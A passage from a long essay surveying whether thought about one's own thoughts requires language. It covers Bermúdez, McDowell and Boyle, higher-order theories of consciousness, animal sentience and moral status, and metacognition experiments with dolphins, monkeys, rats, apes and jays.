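This makes counterexamples hard to find, since Bermúdez can reinterpret an impressive performance as one of the simpler counterparts. He replies that experiments can't establish a philosophical conclusion without arguments about what the results mean. This is fair, but it makes his position depend heavily on his own argument. The philosopher Robert Lurz objected in 2007 that Bermúdez was trying to use reasoning alone to settle a question that research on animals might answer.

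#### Sentences without a public language

The language of thought hypothesis proposes that thinking takes place in a mental language, often called Mentalese (Rescorla, 2019, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*). If so, a thinker could have sentences without speaking. A Mentalese word for whales and one for mammals can combine into a sentence that means whales are mammals. From this and the sentence that Moby Dick is a whale, a thinker can infer that Moby Dick is a mammal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the hypothesis in 1975, arguing that the best psychological theories of the time relied on it.

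Roskies points out that an animal might have Mentalese without a public language, which is an effective reply to Davidson. It is less effective against Bermúdez, who can accept Mentalese and respond that nobody is aware of it. When people go over an argument in their heads, they notice English words, or perhaps pictures, but never Mentalese. Still, his response protects only the claim about conscious reflection, because an animal that could represent its own beliefs unconsciously in Mentalese would metarepresent without words.

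#### Images and maps

Bermúdez illustrates the trouble with images with the thought that a church is to the left of a Chinese restaurant. Someone who can think this must also be able to think other things about the church and to apply "to the left of" to other pairs of objects. The sentence shows these separate abilities because it has separate parts for the church, the restaurant and the relation. A picture of the street shows the church and the restaurant together, and it would also fit the thought that the restaurant is to the right of the church, or that the street has a church in it.

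Bernués and Jorba doubt that images are so limited. Suppose Jan is taller than Júlia, and Júlia is taller than Mia. Someone could picture them side by side and see that Jan is taller than Mia. This is reasoning without words, but the person seems to be thinking about heights, not about thoughts. In another of their examples, someone sees a light on at home, remembers a newspaper page about a public holiday and concludes that their partner has come home early from teaching. This conclusion is about the partner. To reflect in Bermúdez's sense, the person would have to consider whether the newspaper page was good evidence for it.

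Bernués and Jorba give a better example, in which a teenager puts pillows under her blanket and sneaks out. Her mother finds the pillows, realises that her daughter thinks the trick has worked, and plans some awkward questions for the next morning. The mother is thinking about a false belief, perhaps without putting it into words. But our impressions of how we think are unreliable, and she may have had fragments of inner speech without noticing. Bermúdez also thinks that people attribute beliefs less often than philosophers suppose, because simpler ways of understanding one another are usually enough.

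#### Thoughts without words or images

Another challenge comes from interviews by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, in which some people report definite thoughts that involved neither words nor images. He calls this unsymbolized thinking. Lurz used such reports against Bermúdez, and Bernués and Jorba add that people in these interviews describe and examine these thoughts. Someone can at least refer to such a thought as "this thought", which is already a thought about a thought.

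Bermúdez could say that the reports are mistaken, or that the thinking involved some minimal inner speech. But even if he is right, his requirement that a thought must display its structure makes most sense for logic. To check whether a conclusion follows from two premises, a person needs to keep track of their parts. It is less clear why anyone would need to do this to doubt a hunch, or to notice that they keep returning to the same worry. A person can think "I may be wrong about that" without considering how the thought they doubt is structured. Bermúdez's case is therefore stronger for assessing arguments than for simpler declarative metacognition.

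#### Fragments of inner speech

Inner speech often doesn't show the structure of a thought. The philosophers Fernando Martínez-Manrique and Agustín Vicente pointed out in 2010 that it tends to consist of fragments, such as "the meeting!" Like a map, a fragment needs interpretation before it expresses a complete thought. They asked why interpretation should make words, but not maps, suitable for reflection.

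Bernués and Jorba develop this into a dilemma. If unconscious processes work out what a fragment means, then "supermarket!" should serve as well as "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes". If instead the full sentence serves better because it reveals more structure, then ordinary sentences may not reveal enough, since philosophers have long complained that grammar hides logical form. We would need to think in logicians' formulas, and hardly anyone does.

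Bermúdez replies that unconscious processes do settle the meaning, but before the words reach consciousness. We hear our inner speech already interpreted, much as we hear other people's speech. He says he claimed only that inner speech makes thoughts available for reflection, not that it settles meanings. He also denies that ordinary language is too imprecise, since medieval logicians explained in Latin the difference between every farmer beating the same donkey and every farmer beating some donkey or other.

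The point about medieval logicians deals well with the demand for formulas, but the point about interpretation is less successful. If a fragment can come with a complete meaning, perhaps an image can too. Bermúdez sets maps aside in this part of his reply, and he doubts that fragments play much of a role when people use inner speech to reflect. His view therefore depends on the psychological claim that people reflect in fairly complete sentences.

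Unlike Davidson's argument, Bermúdez's supports the view that people need language whenever they think about thoughts, and therefore also to acquire that ability. This makes his view easier to refute, since any case of conscious reflection in someone without access to words would contradict it. Bernués and Jorba cite experiments in which adults judged inferences or predicted what others would do while repeating words aloud, which occupies the inner voice. Evidence from aphasia is relevant in the same way.

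Bernués and Jorba also consider a reading that would avoid such tests, on which words are needed to justify a conclusion but not to reach it. This reading is hard to reconcile with Bermúdez's description of reflection as a conscious mental act. Even on this reading, they argue, a person who reasoned well without inner speech could be justified in the conclusion.

### McDowell and Boyle on transformed minds

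Bermúdez's picture is one of addition, in which people have the thoughts that other animals have and can also reflect on them. John McDowell and Matthew Boyle reject this picture. Danón groups both with Davidson on the link between rational thinking and reflection. McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that concepts are already at work in human perception. Boyle uses the term "additive" for theories on which humans have animal perception and desire plus a separate power of reason. On the alternative, "transformative" view, being able to reason changes what it is to perceive and to want. We can set out the argument as follows:

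1. Humans can ask whether what they perceive gives them a reason to believe something, and whether what they want gives them a reason to act.
2. A perception or desire can give someone a reason only if it already has a conceptual form, which the person could express in a judgement.
3. Having this form makes it a different kind of state.
4. So human perceptions and desires differ in kind from those of animals that cannot reflect, even when nobody is reflecting on them.

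McDowell defended the premise about conceptual form by arguing that if perception were only an impact on the senses, it could cause someone to believe that a bus was coming but could not justify the belief, any more than a blow to the head could. Boyle argues that additive theories face a problem like Descartes's about mind and body. They have to explain how a rational part of the mind can work with an animal part, and why the two make up a single mind.

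Reading gives a rough idea of what transformation might be like. A fluent reader who glances at a shop sign sees words and can't choose to see only shapes. Learning to read changed how the shapes look, rather than just adding an ability to interpret them. McDowell and Boyle think something similar is true of human perception in general.

Visual illusions seem to count against them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. Perception here appears unaffected by reflection, as an additive theory would predict. McDowell can reply that the appearance still presents something we can accept or reject, namely that one line is longer, and that we reject it. His view requires only that we can reason about what perception presents, not that reason controls how things look.

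It is more doubtful that conceptual form makes human experience different in kind from that of other animals. If a person and a dog each burn themselves on a stove, both pull away, protect the injury and avoid the stove afterwards. The person can also wonder whether the burn needs a doctor. This gives human pain an extra role, but it keeps the roles it shares with the dog's pain, and an additive theorist can describe the case by mentioning both the shared roles and the extra one. McDowell did not deny that animals feel pain or are sensitive to their surroundings, but his view conflicts with the idea that humans have exactly the same perceptions as other animals and differ only in being aware of them.

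Human development is another difficulty for the theory. A newborn baby cannot reflect, so its perception must become the transformed kind at some point. McDowell thought that people acquire conceptual capacities through upbringing, above all by learning a language. If the change is gradual, a child's perception must be partly transformed for a long period, and the theory must explain what that means.

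Since McDowell gave language this role in upbringing, his view supports the claim that people need language to acquire the capacity. It does not support the claim that they need language to use it, because a person can see that a bus is coming without saying so, even silently. Boyle's objection to additive theories concerns reason and needs no premise about language, so someone who thought that humans became rational in some other way could accept it.

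### The paradox of self-consciousness

Theories that base self-awareness on language also have to explain how anyone learns the word "I". Bermúdez's *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998) is about this problem. The problem concerns "I"-thoughts, in which people think about themselves as themselves. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a shopper is annoyed that someone is spilling sugar in a supermarket. The shopper is thinking about himself, but he has an "I"-thought, and looks in his own trolley, only when he realises, "I am the one spilling it."

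The paradox arises from two claims, each of which is plausible:

1. People can have "I"-thoughts only if they have mastered the word "I".
2. People can master the word "I" only if they can already have "I"-thoughts.

The first claim is attractive because the obvious way to identify these thoughts is by our use of "I" to express them, so explaining how people use the word seems to be the way to explain the thoughts. The second is attractive because "I" refers to whoever says it, and a child who knew this rule still couldn't use the word without also being able to think, "When I say it, it refers to me." If both claims are true, neither the word nor the thoughts can come first, and no child could learn to say "I". Children do learn, so at least one of the claims is false.

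Bermúdez's solution was to reject the claim that all "I"-thoughts depend on the word "I". He argued that some simpler forms of first-person awareness need neither language nor concepts. When someone walks towards a wall, it fills more and more of their view, so they can see that they are getting closer. People also feel the position of their limbs from inside. They don't have to work out that this information is about themselves. Someone who feels that their legs are crossed, for example, does not wonder whose legs they are. Babies and many animals have this kind of information, and a child could build on it when learning to use "I".

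In his 2026 replies, Bermúdez also connects the adult use of "I" to a practical ability to place a person on a map of the world, which he argues we exercise when we understand someone's use of "I" on a particular occasion. People place themselves on this map by connecting what they see from where they stand with a layout that does not depend on their point of view. Animals that find their way home by unfamiliar routes may have a simple version of this ability, but having it is not the same as being able to think about one's own beliefs.

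The paradox also arises for Davidson. To interpret another person's speech, a child must have some view of what that person believes, but on Davidson's account a child who cannot yet interpret speech has no beliefs. Davidson answered that belief and language depend on each other, and he allowed for borderline cases. But he held that having one belief requires having many, which makes it hard to say what beliefs, if any, a child has while still learning language. Dewart's account of the first speakers has a similar difficulty.

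Bermúdez's two arguments are compatible because they concern different abilities. Simple self-awareness can come before language and help a child learn the word "I". The child can later use that word in sentences such as "I thought it was in the box", and on his view people can consciously reflect on what they believed only by using such sentences.

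## Whether feeling can exist without reflection, and what that means for moral status

Bermúdez denies that animals can consciously reflect on their thoughts, but he does not have to deny that they feel pain. Dewart similarly held that a deer can feel something when it smells a wolf without being aware of its own smelling. Both positions assume that a creature can feel something without representing to itself that it does. Some well-known theories of consciousness imply instead that a creature that cannot represent its own mental states feels nothing. If those theories are true, other animals are sentient only if they also have some form of metarepresentation.

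### First-order and higher-order theories

Theories of both kinds try to explain why some mental states are felt and others are not. People with blindsight, for example, have damage to the brain's primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess whether that area contains an X or an O, they are remarkably accurate, and they can also reach for objects there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* also describes D.F., a patient who lost the ability to see shapes after brain damage. She could only guess at the angle of a slot, but when she posted a letter through it, she turned the letter almost as accurately as anyone else.

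Fred Dretske and Michael Tye defended first-order theories, on which a state is felt if it represents the world in enough detail and is available to guide thought and action. On one such theory, D.F.'s perception of the slot is unfelt because it guides her movements but not her beliefs. On this view, a dog that sees a cat, remembers where it went and looks for it there could have felt experiences without thoughts about seeing.

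Higher-order theories hold that a creature feels a state only if it also represents itself as being in that state. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, contrast conscious states with states that occur without any such representation. In Rosenthal's version, a pain is conscious when it causes a thought like "I am in pain", without the person consciously working this out. The thought is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further conscious thought about it, and so on without end. Someone absorbed in a film can therefore see it consciously without noticing that they are seeing it.

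Peter Carruthers objected that this version required too many thoughts. A person looking down on a city from a tower seems conscious of trees, roads, cars and colours all at once, and would need a thought about each, or a few enormously complicated ones. In his work up to 2005, he held that a perception is felt if it is available to cause higher-order thoughts, whether or not it actually causes any, so a creature must still be capable of such thoughts for its perceptions to be felt.

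Rosenthal also allowed that a higher-order thought could produce a felt pain when there was no first-order pain. He cited dental patients whose nerves were dead but who reported pain when they heard and felt the drill. Critics suggest that fear caused an ordinary pain in these patients, or that they vividly imagined one. Ned Block objected that merely thinking one is in pain should not be awful in the way that pain is. This matters for animals because the awfulness of pain is what worries us. If it belongs to the first-order state, an animal with that state may have everything that makes pain bad. Philosophers had not settled these disputes when the encyclopedia revised its entry in January 2026.

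### What higher-order theories imply for animals

The threat to shared sentience comes from a short argument:

1. A mental state is felt only if the creature can represent itself as being in that state.
2. Animals cannot represent themselves as being in mental states.
3. So animals feel nothing.

Carruthers argued in *Brute Experience* (1989) that all animal experience lacks feeling. He compared it to driving a familiar route while the mind wanders. The driver still steers and brakes, but Carruthers held that this driving does not feel like anything. He thought that people should therefore ignore their sympathy for animals or try to get rid of it.

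The example only weakly supports such a drastic conclusion. The driver may have consciously seen the road and immediately forgotten it. Even if the driver felt nothing, the driver was not paying attention to the road, whereas a dog licking a burned paw is attending closely to the injury. William Lycan once defended a higher-order theory based on an inner form of perception, but he gave it up mainly because he came to think that attention was enough. He saw little reason to regard attention as a representation of one's own mental states.

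The argument would also affect procedural metacognition, which on Proust's account works through feelings of certainty and doubt. If higher-order theories are true and monkeys lack metarepresentation, a monkey that declines a memory test does not feel doubt, and some unfelt signal must guide its choice.

Some higher-order theorists avoid these conclusions by lowering the requirements for a higher-order state. Rocco Gennaro argues that many animals have the concepts they need for thoughts about themselves. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, report that other theorists think simple higher-order representations may be enough for animal consciousness. To feel pain, a dog might need only to register the pain as its own, without any general idea of minds. Bermúdez's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns conscious reflection, and these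 representations can be unconscious. But if such simple representations are enough, then first-order theorists were right that feeling does not require the ability to think "I believe this but may be wrong".

Others argue that if dogs feel pain and lack metarepresentation, higher-order theories must be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* contrasts Carruthers with John Searle, who argued that our everyday belief that dogs have emotions should carry more weight than philosophical doubts. Sympathy alone is weak evidence, since a convincing puppet can arouse it. But the case for higher-order theories is not strong enough to overrule a well-supported belief in animal pain. First-order theories can also explain blindsight and D.F. Higher-order theorists cite some experiments in which the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is more active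 when people consciously see a stimulus, even though they perform no better. According to Paul and colleagues, researchers disagree about how consistent this finding is and what it means.

### Macphail's argument from language

Macphail (1998), a British psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about animals by a different route in *The Evolution of Consciousness*. Euan Macphail was already known for the claim that all vertebrates other than humans are equally intelligent, and that language makes humans the exception. According to Times Higher Education's *The pleasure principle and beyond* (1999), his argument about feeling went roughly as follows:

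1. No behaviour proves that an animal feels pain, because an actor could behave in the same way without pain.
2. Feeling has no obvious function. A reflex protects the body faster than a decision based on pain, and people with blindsight take in visual information without experiencing it.
3. Natural selection therefore cannot explain consciousness, so we should look for its source in something only humans have, namely language.
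4. Infants may use an innate capacity for language to form a concept of self, and there can be no experience without a self to have it.

Macphail presented the last step as speculation. Unlike Dewart, who thought speech changed feelings that animals already had, Macphail suggested that language might make feeling possible.

Actors can behave as if they are in pain when they aren't, but this proves little about animals. An actor can also say "It hurts" without being in pain, so the same reasoning would give us grounds to doubt what other people tell us. Other explanations of an animal's behaviour may be possible, but we need to know which is most likely.

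A person who touches a hot stove pulls away by reflex before feeling much. The pain that follows makes them protect the hand and avoid the stove next time, which the reflex does not do. Even if feeling had no function, it might be a by-product of brain structures that humans share with other mammals, so the lack of a function would not be a reason to link feeling with language.

The final step of Macphail's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "self". If there is pain, it seems plausible that somebody must be having it, but a creature may have a pain without being able to think of itself as a self. Macphail needed to show that experience also requires a concept of self, which does not follow from the claim that experience needs a subject.

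*Crossing the Rubicon* (Corballis, 2020) also challenges the sharp break on which Macphail's argument relied. Corballis thought that language draws on abilities, such as recalling past events and imagining future ones, that other species have to varying degrees. In rats, for example, hippocampal cells that fire at particular places in a maze can later fire in sequences that match a past route or a possible new one. This is not direct evidence about feeling, but it makes it less likely that language arrived as a single addition that could have produced feeling.

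### Carruthers's later position

Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he defends a version of global workspace theory. On this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously in parallel, and a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to the systems for reasoning, memory, planning and speech. This is a first-order theory, and many animals' brains broadcast information in a broadly similar way. Yet according to Simon's review of the book, Carruthers holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals feel.

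Carruthers gives his reasons in a blog post, *The Negative Semantic Argument*. He thinks that felt experience cannot come in degrees. Someone who sees a vague shape in the mist is still definitely having an experience. Broadcasting in the human brain is also all-or-nothing, because neural activity either crosses a threshold or does not. But the systems that receive the broadcast in other species resemble ours only in some respects. Each of us forms the concept of felt experience from our own case, and Carruthers thinks that nothing in this concept determines how much resemblance is enough for it to apply to another species, just as the rules of chess do not determine how many of them could change before the game stopped being chess.

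Another post, *The Positive Semantic Argument*, describes someone attending to their own experience and asking whether a monkey's mind contains a state like it. To find out, we would have to ask what the monkey would judge if it could reflect on its own states. But a monkey that could reflect this way would have a different mind from the one we asked about.

Carruthers thinks experience involves nothing beyond the broadcast, so someone who knew exactly how a monkey's mind worked and how it compared with ours would know everything about that mind.

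In *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, Jonathan Birch raises two problems for Carruthers's view. Most people find it equally obvious that experience cannot come in degrees and that a creature either has it or does not, yet Carruthers thinks no future scientific discovery could overturn the first belief and expects science to overturn the second. Birch also thinks consciousness may depend on a core broadcasting mechanism that many animals definitely share with us. Both objections are strong, and experiments could partly settle the second. If Carruthers is nevertheless right, "animals are sentient" is neither true nor false, which undermines the idea of shared sentience almost as much as his earlier view did.

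### The evidence that animals feel

Injured mammals cry out, nurse their wounds and learn to avoid what hurt them. Their bodies also respond to treatment as ours do. Injured rats respond well to opiates, and researchers test human painkillers on rats because the mechanisms are similar.

Evidence about felt pain extends beyond mammals. In 2021, the biologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid in a chamber they had preferred, and they then avoided that chamber. When the injected octopuses received a local anaesthetic in a chamber they had at first disliked, they came to prefer it. Octopuses given only saline showed neither change. Their behaviour was more than a reflex, because the injected animals later chose places based on what had happened to them there.

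The hardest task is to distinguish felt from unfelt processing in an animal that cannot tell us what it experiences. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig found that monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex could still locate lights in the affected part of their visual field. But when the monkeys could also signal that there was no light, they did so for those lights, much as human patients with similar damage deny seeing anything. In 2020, Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to report whether they had seen a faint light. Activity in a brain area linked to complex thought depended on what the crows reported, not only on whether the light had appeared.

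These experiments are stronger evidence of feeling than ordinary observations of flexible behaviour, because the animals distinguished between stimuli much as people distinguish seen from unseen ones. But a higher-order theorist could accept that healthy monkeys process lights differently from monkeys with blindsight, and still deny that either kind of processing is felt.

In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews gives the text of the 2024 declaration, which she drew up with Birch, Jeff Sebo and other researchers. It says that "there is strong scientific support for attributions of conscious experience" to non-human mammals and to birds. It makes a weaker claim, "at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience", for other vertebrates, such as fish, frogs and lizards, and for "many invertebrates", including at least cephalopods such as octopuses,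 decapods such as crabs, and insects. It adds that where there is such a possibility, "it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions affecting that animal". Andrews says the signatories were not concluding that insects are obviously conscious.

The objection in The Transmitter was that most of the evidence concerns flexible behaviour, which can occur without felt experience. People with blindsight avoid obstacles they say they cannot see, and even decapitated insects show some signs of learning. This is a good reason for caution about insects, but a weaker one for monkeys, since blindsight seems to separate visual responses from conscious sight in them as it does in us. Ben-Yami, a philosopher, objected instead that the declaration was unnecessary because animals obviously have sensations.

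Some sceptics limit their doubts to certain species. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, Key (2014) denies that fish feel pain but accepts that mammals and birds have the brain structures that conscious experience requires. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka use a different test, an open-ended ability to learn by association. This test leads them to attribute consciousness to all vertebrates, many arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and some cephalopods, according to Birch's *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (2019).

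In *Science* in 2025, Andrews, Birch and Sebo defended identifying behaviour and brain features that accompany conscious experience in humans and looking for them in other species. *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that verbal reports are the best measure of consciousness and that claims about animals rest "more on intuitions and beliefs than on data". But its objection is about how to verify consciousness, and it accepts that a creature might be conscious without anything like human language, so it does not support Macphail.

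The evidence makes sentience very likely in mammals and birds, without proving it. The evidence is weaker for fish and weaker still for insects. No finding about animals suggests that feeling begins only with speech.

### Does moral status depend on reflection?

A being has moral status if how others treat it matters for that being's own sake. Proctor (2012), in *Animal Sentience: Where Are We and Where Are We Heading?*, quotes the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that the question is not whether animals can reason or talk but "Can they suffer?" Peter Singer developed this view in *Animal Liberation* (1975), arguing that the capacity to suffer is enough to give a being interests, and that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species.

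*The Moral Insignificance of Self-consciousness* rejects the common view that the ability to think of oneself as oneself creates strong moral reasons against harming or killing a being. This is persuasive for pain, because the pain of a burned hand would still be bad for someone who could not think about having it. Reflection can make suffering worse, as when a patient dreads a diagnosis, but it can also make it easier to bear. A dental patient can take comfort in knowing that the drilling will stop, which an animal at the vet's does not know. Killing is a harder case, because people have plans that death would frustrate.

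#### Korsgaard on moral agents and fellow creatures

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives reflection a large role in morality but doesn't make it a condition of moral status. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that humans can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act. A hungry lion sees an antelope as food but can't ask whether it should eat it. She concludes that only humans can have duties or do wrong.

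Korsgaard denies that this makes humans more important. She thinks anything important must be important to someone. A lion's life matters to the lion as a person's life matters to that person, and there is no neutral point of view from which one of them matters more.

Korsgaard's argument that we have duties to animals starts from Kant. When people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as worth pursuing and expect others to respect it. But much of what they pursue, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, is good for them as animals and not as reasoners. To be consistent, they must therefore value the good of any creature for which things can be good or bad. A more traditional Kantian could reply that only the choices of a rational being give things this value. Korsgaard answers that although only humans can work out moral principles, those principles can also protect creatures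 that cannot.

This position depends on animals being able to feel without reflecting. If only creatures that reflect can feel, and a lion cannot reflect, then nothing can be good or bad for the lion in Korsgaard's sense.

#### Comstock on the unity of animal minds

The philosopher Gary Comstock looked for moral implications in the metacognition experiments. In *Getting It Together*, Comstock and Bauer (2018) discuss monkeys that had to judge whether a screen showed many or few lit pixels, and that tended to decline to answer when it was hard to tell. They agree with Carruthers that the monkeys could do this using only beliefs and desires about the screen and the reward, but they argue that his explanation works only if those states belong to a single, unified mind.

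Suppose one monkey weakly believes that the screen is dense and wants food, while another weakly believes that it is sparse and wants to avoid a penalty. Neither has any reason to hesitate. The same is true of a monkey that loses one belief before acquiring the other. The beliefs can conflict only if one animal has access to both for long enough to make a decision. Comstock and Bauer call this condition Unity, and add that without it we might have to accept minds that do not exist. In one experiment, for example, scientists connected the brains of three monkeys to jointly control an image of an arm. If beliefs and desires did not have to belong to one animal, we could credit the group with a fourth mind.

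Comstock and Bauer use integrated information theory to reach a moral conclusion. The theory holds that a system is more conscious the more information it generates beyond what its parts generate separately. They suggest that, since the monkeys' states are unified, the animals have fairly complex conscious experience and a higher moral standing than sceptics allow.

Unity is a reasonable requirement, but it does not establish feeling, since a pocket calculator also has to hold two numbers at once to add them. Comstock and Bauer say that their principle requires only that the animal has access to its states, not that it feels them. Their moral conclusion therefore depends on integrated information theory, which they admit is controversial. It also depends on linking moral worth to mental complexity, and Singer would reply that a simple mind can suffer badly. They are right on the more modest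 point that a sceptic who explains the monkeys' choices by beliefs, desires and emotions has already credited the animals with a good deal of mental life.

In a later paper, Comstock (2019) argues that metacognition is conscious by definition, so an animal that has it must be conscious. But many researchers also use the word for unconscious monitoring, as Comstock acknowledges. On his definition, a monkey that declines a test has not shown metacognition until we know that its monitoring is conscious. We would need independent evidence of consciousness before we could draw any conclusions about moral status from the experiments.

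#### Infants

Any standard that requires reflection excludes babies, who cannot yet think about their own thoughts. Macphail recognised that his theory might seem to justify mistreating them. In a comment below his blog post, Carruthers says there is no fact of the matter about felt experience in infants and young children either, though he thinks this is unimportant.

Someone who bases moral status on reflection could say that babies matter because they will learn to reflect. But this does not explain why it is wrong to hurt a newborn who has a fatal illness and will never learn, or why a baby's pain is bad when it happens. Another answer is that babies belong to a species whose members normally reflect, but then a baby's moral status depends on what other individuals can do. Korsgaard regards infancy as a stage in a human life, not a separate kind of creature, so the baby and the later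 adult are the same bearer of moral claims. She does not need this point to explain why a baby's pain matters, because she holds that things can be good or bad for a creature that does not reflect.

Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they feared the drugs were dangerous and partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt much pain. In a 1987 trial, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues found that premature babies given the painkiller fentanyl during surgery had smaller stress responses and fewer complications than those who were not.

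## Experiments in which animals can decline a test, look again or bet

A creature can feel pain without keeping track of what it knows, so evidence for sentience does not settle whether any animal has metacognition. Since animals cannot say when they are unsure, psychologists give them problems they sometimes get wrong and an option that is useful when they are likely to be wrong. Depending on the experiment, the animal can decline the problem, look for more information before answering, or bet on an answer it has already given.

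Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), gave four criteria that such an experiment should meet:

1. The animal does something observable that researchers can score for accuracy or efficiency, such as picking out a picture it saw earlier.
2. Its accuracy or efficiency varies.
3. It also does something else observable that could reflect monitoring or regulation, such as skipping a question.
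4. Researchers confirm that the two behaviours go together, for example that the animal skips the questions it would have got wrong.

A student in an exam meets these criteria if the questions she skips are mostly ones she could not have answered. The fourth check is most convincing when researchers control what the subject knows, for instance by testing it on something they never showed it. The criteria concern only behaviour, so an animal could meet them by consulting its memory or by learning that it usually gets certain kinds of problems wrong.

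### Declining a test

Natua, a bottlenose dolphin in Florida, was the first animal to take such a test. In an experiment published in 1995, the psychologist David Smith and his colleagues played Natua a tone. One paddle was correct if the tone was exactly 2,100 hertz, and another was correct if it was lower. The lower tones ranged from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz, so some were easy to tell from 2,100 and others almost impossible. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one.

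Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, report that Natua used the third paddle most when the tone was 14 hertz below 2,100, about an eighth of a semitone and close to the smallest difference he could hear. On easy trials he swam to the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics, but near his limit he slowed down and wavered. Smith and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the experiment: the difficult tones were always the same, so Natua could have learned to avoid those particular sounds. Hampton suggested moving the dolphin to a new range, such as 3,100 hertz against anything lower, to see whether he would decline the hard trials there straight away.

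Later experiments with rhesus monkeys made it harder for the animals to rely on particular stimuli. In 1997, Smith's group had two monkeys judge whether two rectangles filled with lit pixels were equally dense. The researchers continually adjusted the difference in density to keep the task difficult, and they varied the overall density so that no single picture marked a trial as hard. The monkeys declined trials most often near the boundary between "same" and "different". Six people who did the same task behaved almost identically, and their results correlated with the monkeys' at 0.98.

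Smith (2003), in *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*, describes a memory experiment in which monkeys saw four pictures for about a second each, and then a fifth. They could indicate whether the fifth picture had been in the list, or decline to answer. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items in a list best, and they declined most often when the fifth picture came from the middle. The computer assigned pictures to positions at random, so the monkeys could not tell from the picture itself how well they would remember it. However, Hampton points out that a monkey called Baker also declined many trials on which the picture was new, although he was usually right when he answered such trials.

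Smith's group then tried delaying feedback. In 2006, two monkeys judged whether patches of pixels were sparse or dense but learned how they had done only at the end of each block of trials, when the experimenters gave all the rewards first and then all the penalties. This prevented the monkeys from connecting a reward with any particular patch. One of them still declined adaptively. He declined two densities equally often although he got 95% of trials right at one and 24% at the other, so he was not just avoiding the patches that had gone worst for him.

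#### Hampton's monkeys

In all these experiments the test and the option to decline appeared together. Hampton separated them in an experiment with two rhesus monkeys, published in 2001. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose between the memory test and the smaller, certain reward before the test appeared. The test was to pick out the original picture from several. On some trials the monkey could not decline.

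The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. Suppose, for example, that a monkey remembers the picture on half the trials and otherwise guesses among four pictures. If it has to take every test, it will get the remembered half right and a quarter of the rest, for a score of 62.5%. On the tests it accepts, it will still score 62.5% if it declines at random, but 100% if it declines only when it has forgotten. A higher score on chosen tests therefore means that the monkey declined more often when its memory was poor.

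Hampton also manipulated the monkeys' memory directly. When he lengthened the delay, they declined the test more often. On a few trials he showed them no picture at the start, and they declined the great majority of these tests, which made sense because they had nothing to remember. He used new pictures every day, and because the monkeys had to decide before the test pictures appeared, they could not react to how difficult the test looked. One monkey behaved as predicted in every condition and the other in all but one. The sample was small, but no other opt-out experiment of the time excluded so many alternative explanations.

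Monkeys can also decline questions about the order of events. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys saw a list of pictures and had to judge which of two had come first. On a third of trials they had to answer, but on the rest they could avoid the question by touching a thumbs-down symbol. Subias and colleagues report that the monkeys judged their memory for order accurately.

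#### Rats, apes and capuchins

In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal published an opt-out experiment with eight rats. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting two to eight seconds and had to classify it as short or long by pressing one of two levers. Before the levers became available, the rat poked its nose into one of two openings to take or decline the test. A correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned three. Crystal (2019) reports that the rats declined more often as the noises became harder to classify. Their accuracy fell as the task got harder, and it fell further when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

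The averages hide large differences between the rats. A forum post, *Metacognition in the rat*, points out that only three of the eight declined the test even occasionally. In a later experiment, rats could hear the noise again before classifying it, and their behaviour only partly matched what metacognition would predict. The evidence for metacognition is therefore weaker in rats than in rhesus monkeys.

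Great apes have taken a simpler version of the test with real food. An experimenter hid two grapes under one of several cups and put one grape under a "safe" cup. Orangutans and gorillas tended to take the single grape when they lacked the information to find the pair. But when they had to decide whether to take the test before seeing it, only one animal in each experiment declined selectively, so Subias and colleagues think the others may have succeeded in a simpler way.

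Capuchins, which are South American monkeys, did much worse at first. They readily learned to label a patch of pixels "sparse", "dense" or "intermediate", but hardly ever used a response that let them avoid answering. Declining a hard trial can look like labelling a medium patch, but if macaques had treated it that way, capuchins should have learned to decline as easily as they learned "intermediate".

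#### Pigeons and jays

Pigeons have mostly failed these tests of metacognition. Hampton cites experiments published in 1999, 2003 and 2008 in which the birds did not reliably decline difficult tests or judge their own accuracy.

Eurasian jays, members of the crow family that live partly on food they have hidden, did better in a Cambridge study. Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, let each bird watch an experimenter put its favourite food under one of two red cups and its second favourite under a blue cup. The experimenter then shuffled the red cups, once on easy trials and three or four times on hard ones. The jay could lift only one cup, so choosing the blue one gave it a guaranteed reward but no chance of getting its favourite food. Seven birds each completed 44 easy and 44 hard trials.

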